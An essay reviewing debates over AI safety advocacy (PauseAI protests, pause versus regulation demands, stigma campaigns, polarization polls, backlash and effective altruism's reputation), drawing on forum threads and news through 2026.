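Elmore wanted a worldwide pause with no fixed end date. She preferred "Pause AI" to "Align AI", which takes too long to explain, and to "Regulate AI", which could mean almost anything. But participants in the September debate could not agree on what a pause was either, and the organizers found nobody willing to defend the six-month pause in the 2023 letter.

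jacobjacob, in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, brought Elmore together with a maker of videos about AI safety. Miles had carried a sign reading "Careful Now" at a protest outside Meta because he wasn't sure what else would fit on a sign that he fully believed. It felt almost dishonest to him to shout for a policy that he thought had at least a 20% chance of making things worse. Elmore replied that audiences take away something broader than the slogan, namely that AI is dangerous and that people can choose not to build it.

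By the end, Miles was convinced that pausing was better than not pausing, but not that advocating a pause was better than staying quiet. Elmore knew an organizer of the October protest who had come to the opposite view, unsure about a pause but fairly confident that calling for one was good. Both positions are coherent, because a campaign can fail to get its policy adopted and still change which other policies seem reasonable.

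Another dispute was about timing. The researcher Carl Shulman argued that society might get only one chance to pause and should save it for when AI is speeding up its own development. Elmore thought this was wrong about how opinion changes, because an idea becomes more popular as people get used to it. She added that campaigners have to start early if they want a pause to be possible later.

The last premise drew the longest argument. One commenter noted that societies have usually let inventors go ahead and imposed controls after seeing harm, as with leaded gasoline and asbestos, and that the United States began requiring proof of safety for drugs only in 1938. He also distrusted public judgment here. In almost all of 20 countries surveyed, more people called genetically modified food unsafe than safe, despite a strong scientific consensus that it is safe.

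Others replied that bridges and children's toys already need safety certificates. One user proposed dividing the burden of proof. The user said critics had to show that AI could be dangerous in principle, which surveys of experts suggested they had done, and companies should now show that each system is safe. The objector found this reasonable but thought it supported an FDA for AI rather than a pause. David Manheim, another participant, saw little difference between a ban with exceptions for developers who prove safety and a licensing system that forbids everything it hasn't approved.

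### Clare's case for a milder demand

Stephen Clare thought it mattered a great deal in politics whether campaigners demanded a halt or set conditions. Opponents of housing construction, he wrote in October 2023, campaign for better houses rather than against houses. Members of the Campaign to Protect Rural England, the most effective such group in England, ask for homes that are affordable, attractive and harmless to wildlife, and if developers can't meet those conditions, the homes don't get built. Clare advised people worried about AI to demand independent audits, public risk reports, compensation for displaced workers and proof of safety before release. He thought these demands would be easier to accept than a halt and closer to what most of these people wanted, which was safe progress.

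Elmore had already pointed to a similar mechanism. American federal agencies take an average of 3.4 years to complete one kind of environmental assessment, and she would have welcomed a delay like that for AI.

The replies to Clare cited other campaigns. Gideon Futerman observed that the successful movements against genetically modified crops and nuclear power had opposed the technology itself. Charlie Harrison, who had written a case study of the crop protests, doubted that housing was a fair comparison, because builders are much weaker than AI companies and governments do not fear losing a race with China to build housing. He preferred the example of Extinction Rebellion, a British climate group that demanded net-zero emissions by 2025 and, in his view, helped bring the more moderate target of 2050 into the mainstream. The 2050 target did gain ground alongside the demand for 2025, but his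 example does not show how much that demand contributed.

Clare has a limited advantage in the polls, where 70% supported regulation and 51% supported a pause. His advice also better suits campaigners who want safe progress, because they can honestly ask for audits. Elmore wanted an indefinite halt, and if she had hidden that aim by asking only for permits, she would have been doing what Leahy and Gabe called lying.

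### Considerate protest, hostile protest and stigma

A commenter named David asked Elmore not to confuse the outside game with hostility. He noted that Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech was public pressure, but so conciliatory that Malcolm X mocked it. David guessed that King had done more good than Malcolm X, and that the animal charity Mercy for Animals had done more than the confrontational PETA. He worried that an angry tone would make everyone reason worse, and argued that a movement can turn from friendly to confrontational more easily than it can turn back.

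Elmore agreed that friendly tactics should come first and said she would be relieved if they kept working. She ruled out violence but not hostility. She argued that people think they hate PETA even as they move toward its positions and forget that they ever thought otherwise. Her claim is difficult to check, because if people forget who persuaded them, neither their dislike of PETA nor their change of mind can show what PETA achieved. David suggested testing the two approaches by showing people a considerate and a confrontational AI protest and measuring how their attitudes change.

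Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, wanted something harsher than protest. In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023) he predicted that lost jobs, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence would provoke a public backlash against the industry. He described how this could starve AI research of what it needs:

- **Talent:** researchers would leave once friends, partners and landlords treated them as evil.
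- **Money:** investors would avoid AI as many already avoid tobacco and weapons.
- **Suppliers:** chip sellers, banks and law firms would fear guilt by association.
- **Law:** bans would become possible, as they did after the public came to abhor chemical weapons and human cloning.

In that essay, Miller took no position on whether the backlash would be good, but by the time he replied to Clare, he was recommending it. He thought regulation was too slow and weak, and that PauseAI's real value was in stigmatizing the industry, though he acknowledged that many of the group's organizers would disagree.

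Miller notes that fields stigmatized for decades, such as behavior genetics, have filled up with disagreeable people who don't mind being hated. If his plan had the same effect on AI, the researchers who stayed would be the ones least moved by moral objections. Another Forum user predicted that misuse of narrow AI systems would provoke the outrage, so it would not be directed at the general systems that could cause extinction. When Miller later made his case at a conservative conference, a reader of *We need to morally stigmatize anyone associated with building AGI/ASI* complained that he said he didn't want AI to become a partisan issue and then blamed it on liberals.

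### PauseAI's protests and their critics

PauseAI lists fourteen protests between May and November 2023, two of them not officially its own, at places including OpenAI in San Francisco and the United Nations in New York. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* announced PauseAI demonstrations for October 21 in seven locations in six countries. The group planned another for November 1 at Bletchley Park in England, where a summit on AI was taking place. *Organizing a PauseAI protest* advises organizers to have a clear ask, often something more specific than a pause. For example, *Joseph Miller's Quick takes* called in February 2025 for AI safety to be the focus of that month's Paris summit.

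Joseph Miller had explained his reasons for joining in 2024. He wanted a backup plan because few people in AI governance were trying to prevent GPT-6, then hypothetical, from being built, and few alignment researchers expected to have a solution in time. Protest required no new ideas and nobody's permission. It also required little sacrifice from the public, because almost nobody cared deeply about having future AI systems. He expected most people to react only when AI threatened their jobs, and wanted an organization ready by then. Because the protests were so small, one extra person also made a big difference.

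How convincing this is depends partly on how much risk a person will accept. Miller put the limit at about a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction for each new GPT model. A commenter called Matthew would have supported a pause only if the risk was above roughly 1 in 3, with some caveats. He went to the Meta protest anyway because he thought the company was careless about safety, but he was still unsure whether he should have gone.

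Late in 2024 a Forum user asked for criticisms of PauseAI. The answers included:

- **Tone.** Marcus Abramovitch said protesters called company leaders evil and made safety advocates look juvenile. Challenged for a source, he conceded that the chants in his video were "OpenAI sucks" and "Demis Hassabis, reckless". Ben West thought that was tame for a protest.
- **Competence.** One user wrote that Washington runs on experience and relationships, and that two well-connected professionals would do more good than several junior staff.
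- **Imitation.** Another accused PauseAI of copying the climate movement without the scientific consensus behind it. Colbourn replied that AI was about where climate science had been in the late 1980s, with much less time left.
- **Cost of delay.** Matthew Barnett would reject a five-year delay that cut existential risk by 0.001 percentage points, because AI could save many lives in the meantime. He would seriously consider one that cut it by ten points. Two people answered that they expected a cut of about that size or more.
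- **Size.** A critic claimed that only a dozen or so people came to the protests and that this wouldn't change while they focused on extinction.

The last critic also complained about an "abysmal" press release, but it came from Stop AI, a separate group. A year later another commenter made the same mistake, blaming PauseAI for people who had disrupted a talk and called the speaker a murderer. Elmore said she had removed Stop AI's founders from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law. These two mix-ups are better evidence of a harmful radical flank effect than anything in the PETA argument, since Forum users made both, and they follow AI safety much more closely than the general public.

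The prediction about size has not held up. Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reported that hundreds of people joined PauseAI's march in London in November 2026, from the BBC to Downing Street, with signs such as "The stupidest way to die". Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put the crowd at around 1,000. Mills reported that the marchers demanded a moratorium, while Anadolu Ajansı described the demand as stricter regulation. If journalists report one demand as the other, the choice between Elmore's slogan and Clare's may matter less than either thought. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported that campaigners had also gathered at Downing Street in September to ask for stronger safeguards, after an Anthropic researcher put the chance of human extinction within a decade above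 10%.

The same critic had advised PauseAI to give extinction less priority and join people angry about lost jobs and copied artwork. PauseAI tried such an alliance but kept its message. On February 28, 2026, it marched in London with several groups, including Pull the Plug, which campaigns mainly on present harms. Joseph Miller believed it was the first coalition protest of different AI activist groups. In his experience, most people in AI safety liked such coalitions in theory but had misgivings when they met their coalition partners. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, philh (2026), a participant who had never been to a protest before, described coming away with mixed feelings.

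Critics worry that partners will pull the campaign toward their own concerns. One critic in the 2024 thread expected alliances with copyright lobbyists to produce rules on image generators that do nothing to prevent extinction. Another user answered that people worried about extinction might be too weak to win alone, in which case a general slowdown would be better than nothing.

On December 5, 2026, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion held a march in London. Pull the Plug's *Let People Control AI* complained of misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright and environmental damage, and called for democratic oversight. Mills reported hundreds of marchers. The Social Change Lab trial had found that messages about environmental harms made people far more willing to act than messages about extinction did, but this march, with its broader message, doesn't seem to have been larger than PauseAI's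 two weeks earlier. Two rough crowd counts are weak evidence, but they give PauseAI no obvious reason to drop its main message.

### Elmore's break with effective altruism

Elmore's dispute with her old community became personal after a protest at OpenAI in February 2024. OpenAI had revised its usage policy and then taken a Pentagon contract, and she made reversing the change the protest's specific demand. Her press release wrongly said that the company had changed its charter, which she later called its actual guiding document. Mikhail Samin, who attended, published a post that accused her, in its title, of "deceptive messaging" and called for mechanisms to prevent such plans. According to Elmore, he thought she should have corrected the error more forcefully or dropped the demand. She replied that she had confused two words, spent hours tracking down copies to correct, and told the protesters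 in their group chat. She also denied that PauseAI US needed effective altruists' approval. On the EA Forum's *PauseAI* page, Samin's post had 24 karma, while Joseph Miller's post on his reasons for joining had 141.

Misnaming a document is a real error in a campaign that accuses a company of breaking a promise. Elmore's corrections make deliberate deception unlikely, but protesters outside the group chat may never have seen them.

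Later, while raising money for 2026, she announced that she no longer considered herself an effective altruist. She accused the movement's members of wanting to work at AI labs or admire them from a distance. She wrote that they had stayed away from her protests and then cited the small crowds as a reason to dismiss a pause. She also claimed that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the movement, had given her nonsensical reasons for not exploring a pause, and that its motive was to serve Anthropic's interests. She offered no evidence for that motive. PauseAI US had three staff and a projected budget of $440,000, and she hoped to raise $1 million.

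One commenter checked Elmore's complaint against the Forum's records and found mixed evidence. PauseAI had ranked very well in the previous year's donation election, a vote on which charities should share a fund, but narrowly missed receiving money. Elmore's posts on AI had usually earned plenty of karma. She answered that those votes came from younger and less involved readers, and that her dispute was with the Bay Area insiders who held the jobs and the grants. The distinction is fair, since upvoting a post takes less commitment than making a grant or spending a day at a protest.

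Her tone still lost her some sympathy. Tristan, who had worked on a project arguing for grassroots outreach to Congress, told her she was pushing away possible supporters. She accused him of threatening not to care about the problem. A colleague from that project objected that Tristan was the kind of person she should want to hire. But another commenter thought her anger would attract people who shared effective altruism's goals but had grown tired of its manners.

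## Polarization, backlash and the reputation of effective altruism

Many people who doubted Elmore's plan agreed that protests would get attention but worried about what else that attention would bring. There were at least four distinct worries, which Forum threads often lump together, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Feared harm | How outreach would cause it | What would count as evidence |
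|---|---|---|
| Polarization | People take their view of AI from their party, and each side blocks the other's bills | A party gap that widens on the same question, especially where campaigners have been active |
| Backlash against those who warn | People whom the warnings anger or frighten turn on the messengers | Falling trust in the messengers, or officials shutting them out |
| Crying wolf | Years pass without a disaster and people stop listening | Concern that fades as the warnings age |
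| Reputational spillover | People judge a whole group by one member or ally | Opinions of the group that change after people hear about that member |

### The argument that outreach makes AI a party issue

People fear polarization because public campaigns make AI prominent. Politicians can then gain by taking opposite sides on it, and voters who haven't thought much about it adopt their party's position. A law then needs votes from people who see it as the other side's cause. That is often enough to defeat a bill in the US Senate, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster.

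Elmore herself called polarization the biggest downside of public advocacy. Her nightmare was that Donald Trump would say he wanted to "Pause AI", which would make the phrase useless overnight and lead people who dislike him to favor faster development. She didn't think campaigners could remove this risk, but she expected AI to become political whether or not they got involved. If they stayed out, the industry and opportunistic politicians would explain the issue to the public instead. She proposed a coalition so varied that nobody could easily assign it to a party.

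MaxRa thought Elmore had passed over the danger of politicization too quickly. In September 2023 the politics seemed to be going surprisingly well. Members of Congress from both parties sounded sensible, Ursula von der Leyen had raised existential risk in the European Parliament, and Britain was preparing its summit. MaxRa wanted reasonable people to protect that momentum and not add "politicization noise". Elmore's reply only partly meets this worry, because even if AI was bound to become political, campaigners could still make that happen sooner or tie their own cause to one party.

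In an older Forum thread, one commenter wanted EA to drop any group that made AI partisan. Miller doubted that anyone could keep the issue out of party politics, because some party would always gain by claiming it. He guessed that left-wing populists like Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez might turn against AI over unemployment and inequality, and that religious conservatives might do so out of disgust at simulated souls.

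### Party polls and votes in Congress

AI is now prominent enough to check these predictions. According to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), the parties were almost equally concerned about AI in June 2025. Tech Brew (2025) pointed out that Democrats had been less concerned than Republicans in earlier years, so the gap closed as AI became more prominent.

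AI regulation is also popular in both parties. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Support was lowest among independents, at 56%, which would be odd if party loyalty were driving opinion. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* covers a survey whose researchers expected a partisan divide, because the parties disagree about regulating business in general, but found none. Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* describes similar agreement on a formal government review of the most advanced models before their release.

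The parties differ more about who should act. In May 2026, Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently. Most Democrats wanted to coordinate and most Republicans did not.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% | Pew Research Center |
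| AI will threaten humanity's future | 60% | 53% | Cobb County Courier |
| Formal review before release | 76% | 64% | Star-Telegram |
| More regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | Navigator Research |
| Trust the US government to regulate AI effectively | 36% | 54% | Tech Brew |
| Coordinate regulation with other countries | About 60% | About 40% | Fox News |

The gap on coordination is a serious problem for anyone who wants a worldwide pause, which would require a deal with China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a related Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on slowing down if it meant falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize the American lead.

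Opinions of AI companies have also split by party. Democrats and Republicans viewed the companies similarly in 2024, but Democrats' opinions have since worsened and Republicans' have improved, according to a ranking of corporate reputations reported by The Washington Times (2026). The newspaper linked the change to the arrival of an administration that favors the industry. None of these polls shows that outreach caused any partisan split, and this example fits Elmore's view that AI would become political anyway.

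Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. In September 2026, a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge on handling the issue, as Rothschild (2026) reported in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage.

Congress has not split strictly along party lines either. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the policy writer Anton Leicht recounts how 99 senators voted in 2025 to reject a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Popular opposition had reached them through conservatives such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn.

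In 2026 Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a more drastic bill that would halt the construction of data centers. Leicht writes in *Press Play To Continue* that the Republican senator Josh Hawley expressed sympathy with their concerns, while Democratic moderates like Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the bill as "idiocy" and "China First". Leicht expected most lawmakers to avoid any idea that united the two parties' populist wings.

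Miller had guessed right about Ocasio-Cortez. Both sponsors came from the left, though worry about AI is not confined to the left. One bill can't show how Congress will treat AI in general, but Leicht quotes objections from senators on the sponsors' own side, so party division did not stop those senators from supporting it.

### Miller's talk to national conservatives

In September 2025 Miller tried to widen the AI safety coalition by speaking at the National Conservatism conference in Washington. About 1,200 people had registered, including staff from the Trump administration. He thought AI safety advocates leaned left and were ignoring potential allies in the party that held power.

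Audiences often find extinction too speculative, so he spent most of the talk on what superintelligence would do to people who survived it. He said it would ruin education, work, marriage and religion. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would take jobs and never assimilate, and wanted people to treat their developers as traitors to the nation and apostates to the faith.

Miller's post with the text of the talk earned 93 karma on the Forum. One reader, something of a skeptic about existential risk, was glad he had given the talk. Another asked whether he really opposed atheism and transhumanism, and thought it manipulative to talk as if he shared the audience's fears when he didn't. Miller replied that he had been an atheist for decades, was now an agnostic and had no objection to modest genetic selection. But he thought transhumanism had become too close to a movement that welcomes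 machines replacing humanity.

On LessWrong, a user called Kaj said the talk's partisan language could backfire because liberals with no opinion on AI might support it after hearing conservatives condemn it as a leftist, globalist project. Kaj suggested telling conservatives that the two sides were allies on this issue, since even liberals were worried about what chatbots do to relationships. Miller answered that he was fitting his arguments to each audience's values and would talk to liberals about inequality.

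Miller's approach would be safer if each audience heard only its own version, but the conference put his talk on YouTube. Appealing to conservative values probably does little harm there, but blaming liberals gives liberal viewers a reason to take the other side. A left-wing Forum writer proposed something simpler: people should campaign honestly from their own politics, without pretending to belong to the other side.

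Miller considered the talk fairly successful because it drew good questions and interest from conservative media. This evidence is anecdotal, since nobody measured whether the talk changed minds in the room or among liberals who watched it later.

### The dispute over a mass movement

A mass movement would give campaigners even less control over the message than Miller had over his talk. Leicht opposed building one. He thought senators had taken opposition to the 2025 moratorium seriously because it looked spontaneous, and that the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it as the work of a few rich funders if safety groups had organized it beforehand.

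He also expected people with more popular grievances to take over the movement, and thought a crowd could not change its demands as fast as the technology changes. He wrote that a movement built around stopping at GPT-4's level would be unworkable today. He preferred small groups with narrow causes, such as Encode, a youth organization that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

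Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First disagreed, arguing in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that Congress would deal with AI one way or another and that the constituencies that had organized would shape the result. A 2026 Forum post, *ai safety needs a different kind of movement*, argues that moderation has already failed. California's SB 1047 would have required safety plans and outside audits for only the largest models, but AI companies fought it and the governor vetoed it in 2024. The post calls backfire effects "fairly overrated" and expects nonviolent action to be roughly neutral at worst, but it offers no study to support this.

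The post uses a coalition in Pittsburgh as its model. The coalition includes a university EA chapter, two unions of about 1,000 members each, and the Pitt Democrats. The post also suggests approaching No Kings, a protest movement against Trump. These partners could bring far more people than AI safety groups can, but together they look like one party's coalition, which Elmore's big tent was meant to avoid.

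A LessWrong post, *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, offers one possible safeguard. It says AI safety groups should take positions on matters they can't avoid, such as licensing and treaties, and stay silent on immigration or the Middle East, because each unrelated opinion uses up credibility that the whole movement shares. A single organization could follow this rule more easily than a coalition whose members joined because of their other causes. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that little connects striking Hollywood writers, neighbors protesting a data center and researchers writing about the singularity.

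Message tests partly support Leicht's fear of a takeover. In November 2025, the Seismic Foundation and two partners published a test of different ways to present AI risk. Messages about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, while concrete messages about jobs and children mobilized people best. The Social Change Lab trial had broadly similar results. A movement that recruits with the most effective messages will therefore attract many people who care more about other issues than about existential risk.

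These rankings concern what gets people to act. They cannot show whether a warning makes listeners trust the speaker less, or whether Democrats and Republicans disagree more after hearing it. To test that, researchers would have to give people of both parties the same warning from different messengers and compare their responses with those of a group that heard no warning.

A communications specialist from the climate movement proposed a neutral body that would test messages on people with different values and train trusted messengers such as doctors and clergy. The specialist expected only modest effects, and a commenter asked whether public engagement was what AI safety lacked.

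### Backlash against the people who warn

Miller's 2023 essay was about a backlash against the AI industry. In his informal Twitter poll, 69% of the 1,106 people who gave an estimate saw a greater than 20% chance of a strong backlash within 20 years. People who warn about AI could also face a backlash, particularly if someone used their arguments to justify violence.

On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Transformer reported that people in AI quickly did the same, while many commenters on Reddit and Instagram seemed thrilled. The commenters' hostility was toward Altman rather than people warning about AI. But social media jokes are weak evidence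 of wider public opinion, and people disgusted by the attack may not have posted.

At least one campaigner has lost a job over violent language. CAIS parted ways with John Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him to lead public engagement, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later regretted the wording and said he had meant shutting the work down.

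Evidence of a backlash is clearer among powerful people. The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed warnings about AI as "propaganda" paid for by "unaccountable dark money". A pro-AI political fund has reported raising more than $75 million. Leicht wrote that senior administration officials watch where AI safety money goes and readily dismiss advice they can link to its major funders.

Staying quiet might not have prevented this opposition, since AI companies fought even a bill as moderate as SB 1047. If the prospect of regulation provokes opposition, groups that avoid publicity will still face it once they come close to passing a law.

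### Crying wolf

Tomasik feared that a few quiet years would make people ignore the next alarm. In 2023, titotal raised a similar concern, expecting Yudkowsky's proposals to get everyone else labeled Luddites and fearmongers, especially if decades passed without an apocalypse. RobertM replied that this was a guess about public relations and had little bearing on whether the warnings were true.

More than three years later, the public is still paying attention. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% hold that view. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. Navigator Research found that support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025.

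Public worry about AI is good news for the people who warned early, but it doesn't show that the public still trusts them. Somebody who fears AI because of a chatbot at work may never have heard of the TIME essay. Tomasik imagined AI advancing while nothing bad happened. Those conditions haven't quite arisen, because the advances themselves have given people new reasons to worry.

The lab employees' letter of 2026 supports those who said in 2023 that AI progress would be fast. But neither fast progress nor the lack of a catastrophe so far shows whether AI will escape human control. The TIME essay was about superhuman AI and gave no date for it.

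Warnings that name a particular model or year are easier to discredit. The pause letter asked labs to stop at GPT-4, and they have since gone far beyond it without the disaster some signers feared. Opponents can use this against the letter, even though it never predicted that the next model would cause one.

### How messages about AI might hurt effective altruism

When lilly said she had sent the TIME essay to four friends, Wil Perkins strongly objected that sharing it outside the community could drastically change a newcomer's view of effective altruism. lilly answered that TIME had 1.6 million print readers, that the article never mentioned effective altruism, and that her friends had been open to its ideas. Her second point is the best one, since readers can hardly blame a movement they don't know is involved. Another user, Larks, disliked seeing someone criticized on public-relations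 grounds for sharing a publicly available article.

Mathers was more concerned with how effective altruists reason than with their reputation. He thought Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal showed that it was time for them to take seriously their own warnings against naive utilitarianism, which he described as doing "crazy-sounding stuff" because a quick expected-value calculation favors it. His comment received 40 karma in jacquesthibs's thread. Bensinger agreed with the warning but still thought the proposal was good.

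Allies can cause the same trouble. The unease over Musk's signature on the pause letter was partly based on guesses about how other people would react, and nobody tested whether his signature made readers trust the letter less.

In another thread, jackva complained that the Forum had not learned from "the communicative mistakes of 2022". The complaint was about a public debate week on trading off extinction against other risks and lost benefits, probably the one that Tremlett (2026), in *Propose a debate topic*, dates to March 2025. jackva saw no practical use in settling the question and thought that debating it in public made the movement look out of touch with more than 95% of people trying to do good. jackva didn't say what the mistakes of 2022 were, but objected to "again" pushing arguments that alienate people, which seems to refer to abstract philosophy more than to financial fraud.

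ThomasW expected this kind of damage to shrink as more people spoke about AI. He thought one bad article could hurt everybody when there were only a few major ones, but that credibility would now vary widely from speaker to speaker. He neither expected nor wanted everyone to agree on a single message. Elmore made the same argument with an example from animal advocacy, where the Good Food Institute can celebrate an investment by the meat company Tyson while the Humane League campaigns against Tyson.

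David had met people who were much less open to his arguments about animal welfare because other vegans had sworn at them. Similarly, Forum users had blamed PauseAI for what Stop AI did, even though many groups were speaking about AI by then. Having more groups helps only if listeners can tell them apart, and Leicht doubted that they could when activists and policy groups share the same funders.

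### How effective altruism's name might hurt AI safety

Scandals in effective altruism can also harm AI safety. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. He had been one of effective altruism's best-known donors. Leicht thought the scandal had badly damaged AI safety, and feared that visible protests gone wrong would do even more harm because they attract more coverage.

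The movement's ties to AI companies also cause suspicion. Transformer wrote that AI safety and EA share donors and conferences to such an extent that the public can hardly tell them apart. It also repeated a former Biden official's remark that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as nearly as hostile to business as Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil". The AI researcher Daniel Filan compared the situation to people deeply worried about climate change having founded the three biggest oil companies. CAIS later distanced itself somewhat from Anthropic with a statement calling the company unsafe, but it is hard to tell whether people outside the field noticed.

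These claims rest on anecdotes, since nobody making them cited a survey of EA's public image. The closest evidence is a survey from around 2024 that asked 17 prominent AI safety experts what mistakes their community was making. Their biggest complaints were overly theoretical arguments and insularity. The survey did not measure what the public thinks of the community.

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, which received 477 karma, William MacAskill (2025) argued that effective altruists should worry less about their image. He thought they had developed a "PR mentality" after FTX, focusing on what was good for the movement's brand instead of which ideas were true and important. In his view this had failed even as public relations, since online discussion had declined and more people had come to see EA as a thing of the past.

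*Effective altruism in the age of AGI* also argues that the movement can no longer hope for almost everyone to like it. People on the left object to its billionaires, people on the right to SB 1047, and people in the technology industry to Altman's brief firing in 2023. MacAskill found this liberating, because each further controversy does less harm to a movement that will be controversial anyway.

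That reasoning works better for EA than for AI safety, because a policy group that still gets meetings with both parties has a lot to lose, while a movement with a bad name may not. MacAskill's advice also doesn't fully answer jackva, because MacAskill was defending important arguments and jackva was complaining about ones with little practical use.
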